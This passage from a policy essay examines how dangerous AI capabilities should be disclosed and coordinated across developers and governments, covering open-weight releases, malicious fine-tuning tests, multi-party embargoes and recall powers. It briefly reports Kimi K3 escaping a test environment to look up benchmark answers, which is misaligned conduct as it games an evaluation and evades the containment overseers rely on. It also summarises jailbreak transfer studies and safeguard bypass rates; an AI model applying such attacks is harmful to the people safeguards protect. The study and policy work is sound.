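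The companies that host the largest open models remain one point of control. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so most users rent access from a company that runs it. Those companies could monitor their customers, but a government or a rich criminal group could avoid this by buying its own hardware.

### The days before the weights come out

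Moonshot made Kimi K3 available through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested the hosted version and reported on 23 July that its safeguards were weak, which left Moonshot four days to react. It released the weights anyway. Constantin reports that in August the model escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Because the weights were already public, Moonshot could correct only its next model.

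The next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was hosted from 23 October, and its weights came out twelve days later, on 4 November. UK AISI needs about that long to run automated tests and write a report, which would leave no time for specialists to follow up any worrying result. If a developer waited two months between hosting a model and publishing its weights, outside testers would have a real chance to change its mind about publishing, though the developer would lose some of its lead over competitors.

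### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Testing an open-weight model as released can understate the danger, since an attacker may retrain it first. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI therefore played the attacker. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call the method malicious fine-tuning:

1. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a threat and trained the model on them by trial and error, with web browsing.
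2. For hacking, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.
3. They compared the retrained models with other companies' open-weight models and with closed models, including OpenAI's own o3.

The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, which was below the "High" level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well on most biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open models, and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

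This is a much better test than asking the finished model dangerous questions. OpenAI used training systems that few attackers could match, which makes the result more reassuring. But attackers have years to work on the weights and can use training methods and data that did not exist in August 2025. OpenAI also set the threshold and judged the result itself. A developer that publishes such a test should say how much computing power and data its testers used, so that others can tell when the conclusion is out of date.

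### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to make its model less dangerous before release. It had noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the later reinforcement learning. The company removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

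The company then tested the effect on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run arbitrary code on the target. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 81 percent for the released version and 33.3 percent for the previous model, Kimi K3.

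The filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the released model was still far better at hacking than the one it replaced. Filtering had worked better for biology. A test like OpenAI's would measure how much it would cost an attacker to restore the 9.5 percentage points of performance lost to filtering.

Moonshot says it does not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The company argues that K3.1 Pro meets this standard because it trails closed models that have been public for at least three months. Maier welcomes the before-and-after comparison but points out that outsiders can't check the claim about closed models, which rests on Moonshot's own benchmark.

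### Government tests without an agreement

CAISI doesn't need a developer's permission to test a model that anyone can download, and no confidentiality agreement limits what it can publish. It has used this freedom mainly on Chinese models. In April, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best closed models. In June, CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only four months before.

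The joint assessment of Kimi K3 gives the most detail about hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests:

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: overall score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench: flaws used to run code of the attacker's choosing | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41, on average |
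| Simulated company network: average steps completed, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards so that refusals would not hide what those models could do.

The assessment has limits, most of which UK AISI and CAISI acknowledge. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only some of their tests, and they estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. That benchmark covers security flaws in only one component of the Chrome browser. The simulated network had no active defenders. The result was also soon out of date, because three months later K3.1 Pro scored more than twice as high as K3 on Moonshot's test.

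Readers may also suspect that CAISI has a national interest in the results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, security, cost, and adoption. According to NIST, the later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking included a "CCP alignment score". A model's cost and political slant are weak evidence of whether it can help an attacker. UK AISI's involvement makes the Kimi K3 results more credible, and anyone who doubts them can download the model and repeat the tests.

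### The lag as warning time

Open-weight models tend to match the abilities of closed models some months later. A dangerous capability in a closed model is therefore an early warning that anyone may soon be able to download a model with a similar capability.

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in hacking (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The estimate is based on GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. UK AISI's estimate was four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

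The lag in overall ability is shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures it from the day a public closed model first at least matched an open model's score to the day the open model's weights came out. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the gap was 64 days. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared.

These estimates depend heavily on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers may be training their models to do well on tests they can see, in which case public scores understate how far behind open models are. But Barry's estimate predates the release of K3.1 Pro's weights, so the lag in hacking may have shrunk since. Defenders should plan for the short end of the range, because preparing too early does much less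 harm than preparing too late.

If the developer reports promptly, the government's warning can be longer than the lag between closed and open models. Raschka measures the lag from the day a closed model became public and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a developer tells the government about a hacking capability two months before releasing the model, and open models take six months after the release to catch up, defenders have eight months instead of the six they would have if the developer waited until release day. Both periods could be shorter if another company trains its model on the closed model's answers.

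### Six months of preparation for Firefox

GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026, four months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete attacks on its own. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, but they also cite an assessment by CAISI, which reached a similar view of the model's strength.

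Defenders, including Project Glasswing's partners, used the time between the two models to find flaws. Once a flaw is fixed, GLM-5.3 can't exploit it on an updated system. By late October, Firefox and Chrome were both shipping weekly updates, which shortens users' wait for fixes.

But in the same month, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could still break into Firefox. Mozilla develops the browser in public, so its fixes are visible before they reach users. The Epoch AI team gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each version came out. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. The attack worked on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. It cost about $1,000 in computing per version, and the fastest attempt took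 12 hours.

The $1,000 figure understates the difficulty of the experiment. The team spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, much of it on building a realistic test environment, and spent a similar amount on Chrome without producing a working attack. Still, a criminal would need to do the preparation only once, and no company hosting GLM-5.3 blocked the team's requests.

Six months was therefore enough to fix many flaws and speed up releases, but not enough to close the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and moving them out of beta versions faster. Mozilla could have started doing both in April if someone had told it to expect this particular attack. An early notice is more useful if it describes how attackers are likely to use a capability as well as how strong it is.

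### The argument over added risk

Developers often defend an open release by saying it adds little to what attackers already have. OpenAI made this argument about the biological risks of gpt-oss, and Moonshot makes it about hacking. The principle is sound, since withholding a model protects nobody if attackers can download an equally capable one.

It is hard to choose what to compare an open-weight model with. Moonshot compares K3.1 Pro with closed models, but those have safeguards, and their developers can ban users. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts using simple techniques that failed against Claude. Closed models are still relevant because skilled attackers can jailbreak them, but a fair comparison would give most weight to other open models.

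K3.1 Pro does reasonably well on that comparison. Constantin reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on Moonshot's hacking test. The filtering lowered K3.1 Pro's score by 9.5 points, from about five points above V4.1-Flash's to about five points below it, so the reduction mattered more than it first appears to.

Still, a series of releases can add up to a large increase in risk, even when each adds little. If every developer is allowed to go slightly beyond the best existing open model, the baseline keeps rising and no single release looks unacceptable. Governments could therefore also set an absolute limit, for example that nobody should publish weights that give a novice substantial help with a pathogen, whatever other models can do.

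Restrictions on closed models can still delay the spread of a dangerous capability by months, though they can't keep it rare for long. In July 2026 the open-weight model Kimi K3 could not fully exploit any of the 41 Chrome flaws, while the best closed models fully exploited about half. Uren (2026) was therefore premature in arguing a month earlier, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that restricting closed models had become pointless because open ones were catching up.

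Open models also help defenders. A hospital or a small software project outside Glasswing can use one to check its own code without asking Anthropic for access or sending confidential files to another company. Moonshot makes this argument about older systems that rarely get a security review. Users can also adapt open models to their own needs. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on a phone with no signal. It also says that Washington recently debated banning open models and decided against it.

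Most of these benefits don't depend on the most dangerous skills. A cassava app, for example, needs none of them. Hacking is a harder case because defenders and attackers need much the same skills, and Ament and colleagues make no claim about which side gains more overall. The case for withholding weights is stronger in biology, where far fewer people need the dangerous knowledge for defence.

### When the developer is abroad or anonymous

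If the weights are not yet public, the finder should contact the developer first, whatever country it is in, because nobody else can easily stop the release. The deadline is the planned publication date. With only 12 days between hosting and release, the finder should also tell a government institute the same day, so that the institute can repeat the test on the hosted version. With Moonshot, the finder could appeal to the company's own principle by showing that the model outperforms every public closed model at hacking.

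A foreign developer may pass the report on to its own government, as witnesses thought Intel's Chinese customers had done with Spectre, which is another reason to leave out working attacks and unpatched flaws. The developer's government may also have powers that CAISI lacks. AsiaOne reports that in October China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding vulnerabilities. It is unclear whether these would cover a general-purpose model that anyone can download. A finder outside China would do better to raise that question through their own government.

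An anonymous developer usually gives no notice of a release and may never answer a message. Whoever discovers the dangerous capability can ask the website hosting the weights to take them down, which slows the spread a little. They can also warn the companies that rent out access to the model. These companies can't stop someone who runs the model on their own hardware, but they could block many less capable attackers.

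Once a model's weights are public, the most useful people to tell are those who can protect the likely targets. For a hacking capability, they include CISA or its foreign equivalents and the makers of the software at risk. The Firefox attack relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Ament and colleagues reported to Mozilla. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, and Epoch AI published its findings two days later, according to its *Open-weight models*. Waiting longer to publish would have protected few people, because anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.3 could have run the same experiment.

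## The same capability in several developers' models

A dangerous capability rarely stays with one developer for long. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and by the end of the month a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved a complex hacking exercise built by UK AISI, according to *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026). A finder that tells only the developer whose model it tested may leave several equally dangerous models unexamined.

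### Why developers end up with the same problems

Developers use similar methods and train on much of the same public text and code, so their models tend to gain the same skills at about the same time. Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, notes that leading models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all scored around 80 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, at the start of 2026. A year earlier, researchers had forecast a score of 87 percent. Meserole argues that Mythos Preview's hacking ability also followed the trend and should not have surprised anyone.

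Distillation is a more direct route, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Meserole warns that this passes on the capability but not the safeguards. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation is also a common and legitimate technique. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one of several reasons for the developers' progress.

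Models can share weaknesses in their safeguards too. *JailBound* (2026) tested attacks developed on a small open-weight Qwen model against other companies' models. The attacks succeeded 21 percent of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 30 percent against GPT-4.1, 36 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 41 percent against a small Llama model. An attacker can therefore practise on a private copy of an open model, where nobody is watching, before trying a closed one. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 20 open-weight models and found that models with more similar internals were more likely to be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks.

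But many attacks that work on one model fail on others. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether attackers could trick 14 models into making payments without permission. Excluding a level where the prompt told the model to comply, 73 attacks that used several messages beat at least one model. Of these, 33 beat only one, and none beat more than five. A finding in one model is a good reason to test the others, but it doesn't show that they have the same problem.

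### How software vendors share a secret

Software vendors often share flaws because they use the same components or follow the same technical standard. If they don't coordinate, a fix can take years to spread. In 1999 djbdns, a program that looks up internet addresses, included a defence against a weakness in the protocol that all such programs use. People stressed its importance on public mailing lists, but many competing programs lacked it until 2008, when someone demonstrated a practical attack. FIRST, an international association of security teams, gives this example in its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020).

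FIRST recommends that a case with several coordinators have a single lead. CERT/CC's *Adding Participants to an Embargoed Case* advises starting with a small group, agreeing on an embargo, and asking each newcomer to accept it before seeing the report. If the participants can't agree, a neutral coordinator can settle the dispute. For an AI finding, a developer should not be the lead, because it would learn about its rivals' weaknesses and could gain from delaying their products.

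CERT/CC wants every known vendor of the affected software to take part, and it sometimes wants government agencies that protect critical infrastructure to join them. But each added party makes a leak more likely. CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* supposes that each party has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking. The chance of a leak is then 1 percent with 10 parties and 63 percent with 1,000. CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors about flaws in Log4j, which is widely used software, and on the same assumption the chance of a leak would be 81 percent.

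Few companies build the most advanced AI models. If ten developers shared a secret and each had a 1 percent chance of leaking it, there would be about a 90 percent chance that none of them did. Competition between developers is probably a bigger obstacle to sharing than the risk of leaks.

The participants also need one publication date, because a vendor that publishes its fix early can reveal the same flaw in everyone else's products. When they propose different dates, CERT/CC recommends accepting the earliest and then negotiating any extension. According to a working draft from NTIA (2015), the US agency that worked with FIRST on the guidelines, a common date puts pressure on fast vendors to wait for the slowest, since protecting their own users early could get them excluded next time. AI developers could instead add safeguards as soon as they are ready and reserve the common date for the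 public notice, but attackers might notice what one model has started refusing and try it on the others.

FIRST advises that if the secret leaks, vendors should quickly tell users about any measures that reduce the risk. According to the NTIA draft, a silent leak is worse than a public one, because attackers have the information while the participants believe the embargo is holding. FIRST suggests that a group could expel a member that leaks.

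A vendor can also refuse to join an embargo. According to the NTIA draft, OpenBSD would not wait for embargoes to end. CERT/CC's options for such a vendor include shortening the embargo, telling the vendor later or leaving it out. A software vendor left out can still read the advisory and write a patch, but an AI developer left out of a warning might release a dangerous model in the meantime.

### A disclosure centre for AI

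Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed in 2025 that AI adopt three customs from software security: standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes run by developers, and legal protection for outside testers. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, describe a Disclosure Coordination Center that would tie these together. It would work like this:

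1. A researcher files a standard report giving the system, the flaw, how to reproduce it and, for harmful outputs, how often they appear.
2. The centre sends the report to everyone affected, which could include rival developers, companies that host models, app makers and government agencies.
3. For a sensitive flaw, the centre sets a period of silence and handles requests to extend it.
4. After that period, the centre tells the public.

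The proposal would suit jailbreaks best. For a dangerous capability with no fix, the centre would need some event other than a patch to end confidentiality. It would also need someone who could judge whether a result was serious, and the researchers who can do that often work for the developers.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. It also introduced a free tool that produces one report for many recipients. The tool accepts reports of hazards that have not yet hurt anyone, so a capability finding could qualify. It does not store reports centrally, which avoids creating a tempting target for attackers.

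At its launch in July, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, say that a researcher could spend a day or more filling in forms to notify a dozen organisations separately. One possible recipient is the Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the institute can coordinate a response among several vendors.

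Contracts are another obstacle. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the confidentiality terms of OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological and chemical bounty programmes leave it unclear whether a researcher may report the same jailbreak to a second developer. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks explicitly allows this. The second developer also might not respond. When Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon, Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

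### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

The leading American developers already have a private channel for sharing information about dangerous capabilities. In March 2025 the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information: flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and "capabilities of concern". The third category covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, hacking, and models acting on their own. The Forum's issue brief of May 2026 lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Members may use the shared information only for safety and security, such as improving tests or safeguards.

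SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are not members of the Forum, and the agreement did not originally cover sharing with governments. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies.

Members have used the channel, but there is little public information about how much. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes early trials in which the Forum notified researchers at other companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing. A February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and had used shared information to develop guidance on requests with both harmless and dangerous uses. It gives no figures and no example of a developer warning the others about a dangerous capability.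 *Frontier Model Forum*, a post on a business website, cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the channel to detect distillation by Chinese companies. Detecting distillation protects the members' commercial interests as well as the public, so it is weak evidence that they would share information that only helped a rival.

### Whether to warn rivals

Suppose a developer discovers that its unreleased model can take over a hospital's network. FIRST says vendors don't normally need to coordinate over a flaw in an unreleased product, but makes an exception if similar products could have the same flaw. By that standard, the developer should consider warning its rivals even if it decides not to release the model.

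A warning could also encourage a rival to pursue the capability. In a hypothetical example, a rival that gets no warning develops the capability in eight months, releases the model, and takes another three months to notice the danger and add safeguards. With a warning, the rival develops it in six months. If it adds effective safeguards before release, the warning prevents three months of exposure. If it ignores the danger, the three months of exposure start two months earlier, which gives hospitals less time to prepare.

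Whether to warn a rival therefore depends on whether it will act on the warning and how much it would learn from it. When a skill follows a public trend, a rival already expects to reach it. The cryptographic weaknesses were more surprising, but two companies found some separately, so secrecy between them might not have delayed either for long. In both cases, the developer that finds the capability can share the test without explaining how it trained the model.

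A developer that tells only a government avoids helping competitors, but officials may then treat a problem shared by several developers as one company's. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and had it identify several software flaws. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the finding during a White House call about something else. The next day, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users.

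In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and others could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Yet Axios reported in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that an administration official said they did not view other models as national security threats. Anthropic had an interest in showing that its model was no worse than others, but officials could have run the comparison themselves before acting.

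*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models across the industry. CAISI could also reproduce capability findings and check for them in other models, since it has testing agreements with several competing developers. It could tell each developer the result for its own model without naming the company that made the discovery. This seems the best way to resolve the dilemma, because rivals would get a warning they could act on but learn little about the first developer's work.

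However, the comparison should not excuse every developer from acting. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks gives its lowest rating to a technique that adds nothing to attackers' existing tools. That makes sense for a harmless shortcut, but if five models share a serious weakness, each developer could point to the other four and none would have to fix it. A coordinator should also ask how much safer people would be if all five developers fixed it together.

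### Developers outside the group

A small developer may have nobody to read a warning or run a difficult biology test, so a ready-made safeguard would often help it more. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), defences developed for one model also helped protect others, and they worked slightly better when they came from a model that behaved similarly. Larger developers could share such defences without revealing much about their most capable models.

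Chinese developers are harder to include. CERT/CC notes that some participants must by law tell a government agency about flaws, and that other participants may regard that agency as an adversary. It suggests treating those with this legal duty like participants that have very short embargoes, which can mean telling them last. But Kimi K2.7 reproduced Amazon's results, so a warning system that permanently excluded its developer, Moonshot, would miss some of the relevant models. A finder could send Moonshot the conclusion and a harmless version of the test, without the method.

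A warning has to reach an open-weight developer before that developer publishes the weights. The other participants should therefore base their schedule on the next planned open release, even if its developer is not part of the group.

### Antitrust law and the Paris Call

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, particularly agreements to limit what they sell. Sending a rival a test result is very different from making such an agreement. A common embargo could come closer, because AI developers might have to agree to release nothing for a period, whereas software vendors agree on a release date.

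Companies have some reason to worry about antitrust claims. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

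Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. In June, Meserole had asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. Guidance is probably enough for warnings. It could confirm that developers may share safeguards and test results that show dangerous capabilities, provided each developer decides for itself whether to release its model. A joint delay is legally riskier, and developers would be safer if a government with the legal power to order the delay did so.

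Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web, the signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The Call sets no deadlines. Like the incident reports that California and New York require, the promised alerts might not cover a capability found in testing.

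## Recall powers and government responses

A warning about a dangerous capability may achieve little if the agency that receives it can't act on it, as with CISA and the report on SS7. Regulators of consumer products and cars, by contrast, can stop sales, order repairs and make companies warn the public, sometimes before any repair exists.

### Recalling a consumer product

In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Act makes manufacturers, distributors and retailers report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) immediately if they have information reasonably suggesting that a product:

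- breaks a safety rule;
- has a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury to the public; or
- creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

CPSC guidance defines "immediately" as within 24 hours. A company that is unsure may investigate first, normally for no more than 10 working days. After that, the commission presumes that the company knows whatever a diligent investigation would have found, so a company can't escape the duty by not investigating. The duty applies even if the product hasn't hurt anyone, whereas California's AI law mostly requires an incident report only after harm has occurred.

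After a hearing, the commission can order a company to stop distributing a product and warn the public. It can also make the company repair the product, replace it or refund the price, less an allowance for use if the customer has had it for a year or more. The company has to submit a plan, which the commission can later change if it isn't working. In urgent cases, a court can order a recall directly under a separate section of the U.S. Code.

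This law probably doesn't cover AI models, and copying it for them would leave a gap. The duty to report extends to products that are dangerous without being defective, but the commission can order a recall only if a product is defective or breaks a rule, and a dangerous capability may involve neither. The commission must also consider whether a repair changes what the product is meant to do, which would be a problem if removing a model's hacking skill also made it much worse at coding.

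The U.S. Code's *Public disclosure of information* also restricts when the commission can name a dangerous product. The commission normally has to give the manufacturer 15 days' notice and a chance to comment first. If the company disputes the information, it gets at least five more days' notice and can ask a federal court to block the release. The commission must also keep companies' own hazard reports secret unless, for example, it files a complaint, reaches a settlement or finds that public safety requires disclosure.

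Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, calls this system an "effective veto" for manufacturers. The group thinks the system probably explains why the commission once issued a generic warning about infant sleepers without naming Fisher-Price, although it knew of numerous deaths linked to that company's product. A defence of the rule published by the law firm Mintz (2020) points out that the commission can shorten the notice periods and that companies very rarely sue. Both sides may be right, because an agency can avoid a lawsuit by settling for a vague warning. For AI, 15 days would in any case be too long, since Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro only 12 days after it began hosting the model.

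### Warning car owners before a repair exists

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Defect and Noncompliance Notification* (2022) requires a vehicle manufacturer to notify owners within 60 days of reporting a safety defect to the agency, even if it has no repair to offer. In that case, the manufacturer must write again when it has one. The agency can set a specific date for notifying owners after considering how severe the risk is, how long the repair will take and whether owners can protect themselves in the meantime.

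The letter must describe the defect, the risk and any precautions, and it may not imply that the defect doesn't exist. If a manufacturer challenges NHTSA's decision in court, NHTSA can make it send owners a provisional notice summarising both sides' evidence. A similar notice would suit disputed AI findings, since people could take precautions before a court ruled.

Warning people before a repair is available may make some of them less likely to get it later. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) covers 3,297 recalls from 2010 to 2022. Owners had about 80 percent of vehicles repaired when manufacturers offered a repair within 60 days, but about 50 percent when the offer took a year. An owner who calls a dealer and learns there are no parts may not call again. But the slow recalls included many older cars, whose owners are less likely to get repairs anyway, so delay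 probably explains only part of the difference.

### The Takata recall

The largest case of notice without a remedy involved air bags made by Takata. Their inflators could explode even in minor crashes, and the danger grew with age, heat and humidity. According to NHTSA's *FCA Issues “Do Not Drive” Warning for All Vehicles with Unrepaired Takata*, the air bags have killed 28 people in the United States and reportedly injured at least 400. Manufacturers have recalled more than 67 million of the air bags there.

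Dealers had repaired only about 6 percent of the affected vehicles when NHTSA demanded in November 2014 that regional recalls become national, according to Insurance Journal's *8 Million Cars Recalled for Air Bags; Only 6% Repaired* (2014). Takata argued that a wider recall could lead to more deaths by worsening the shortage of parts. The concern was reasonable, because a spare part would do more good in an old car in Florida than in a newer one in Maine. But it justified rationing parts, not leaving owners uninformed. From late 2015, NHTSA sorted vehicles by risk into priority groups, eventually 12, and set manufacturers deadlines for each.

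Owners further down the list received interim letters. A dealer notice from Mazda (2016) shows which owners were to get a "Parts NOT YET Available" letter, by climate zone and model year. Subaru told some owners not to let anyone ride in the front passenger seat until the car was repaired, according to Consumerist's *Why Is Subaru Telling Me To Keep People Out Of The Passenger* (2017). Some dealers fitted interim air bags that were safer for a few years but would then need replacing. NHTSA gave those vehicles a lower priority, but their owners could still get a free final repair.

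Manufacturers issued "do not drive" warnings for the most dangerous vehicles. NHTSA reports that the repair rate for 2006 Ford Rangers under such a warning rose from 6 percent in January 2018 to 82 percent that October. NHTSA later reported a death in a 2006 Ranger that was already under the warning.

Manufacturers missed NHTSA's main deadline. More than 7 million of the nearly 20 million air bags due for repair by the end of 2017 were still in cars, according to SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Regulators Slam Low Takata Air Bag Recall Rate by Carmakers* (2018). By December 2020 the completion rate for the first ten groups was 79 percent, according to Buretta's *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (2020). Buretta, the recall's independent monitor, credits a combination of frequent calls and texts, simpler language, home visits and free loan cars. Owners were hard to find because, once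 60 percent of the repairs were done, registration records were wrong for about half of the remaining vehicles.

In February 2026 NHTSA put the recall's completion rate at about 98 percent, according to Michigan Public (2026). *CARFAX* (2026), published by Digital Dealer that month, gave the vehicle-history company's estimate that more than 5 million vehicles still had the defective air bags. Two percent of 67 million is about 1.3 million, so NHTSA and CARFAX must be counting differently. An earlier investigation, reported by Good Morning America, found that NHTSA staff were not verifying completion rates. An agency that orders an AI recall should check the results itself.

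### Powers over AI models

Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can first evaluate the model and discuss remedies with the developer. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power is still largely untested.

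The main weakness of Europe's recall power is that it covers only the European market. A developer could withdraw a model from Europe and keep selling it elsewhere. Attackers abroad could still use the model against European hospitals, which could no longer use it to find flaws in their own systems.

The US government has no general power to recall a model. CAISI can test models but not ban them, and Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing. In June 2026 officials improvised by imposing export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. This was about as fast as a recall could be. But export controls are meant for keeping technology from foreigners, not for judging whether a product is safe. Officials also acted without any public process for comparing Fable 5 with its rivals or saying what Anthropic had to fix.

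Several proposals would give the government clearer powers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the government should be able to block risky training. He would also require outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and have a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic could afford compliance more easily than a new competitor could. Exempting smaller developers would help, provided their models are less capable.

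*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) offers a better argument for stopping a model before it exists. It argues that once a developer has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, nobody could prove to other governments that every copy had been deleted. Ordinary training creates many copies. A model that took 10,000 or more chips to train may run on only a few, so governments would have to monitor far more computers to contain it than to prevent its training.

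Barnett acknowledges that nobody knows before training what a model will be able to do. Evaluators need a model to test before they can report a dangerous capability. A power to block training would therefore come too late for the reported model, though a government could use it to stop the developer from building a more dangerous successor.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. A ban would avoid disputes over each finding, but the magazine Reason objects that this one would criminalise today's AI. The ban would also leave foreign developers free to continue unless their governments joined in. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority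 for the next Congress.

The Senate draft that would override state AI laws is closer to product law, since it would let the federal government block particular models it considers unsafe. But states would give up their own reporting duties in return. Congress should not accept that trade unless the federal law contains a reporting duty at least as strong.

### What a recall would mean for a model

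How much a recall could achieve depends mostly on who holds copies of the model.

| | Served only by its developer | Licensed to other companies | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping sale | The developer switches off access | Every licensee switches off its copy | The developer removes the official download, but existing copies still work |
| Notifying users | A message to every account | Licensees have to contact their own customers | A public notice, since nobody has a full list of users |
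| Repair | New safeguards or a replacement model for everyone at once | Licensees install the new version, and someone checks | A safer version, which attackers can ignore |
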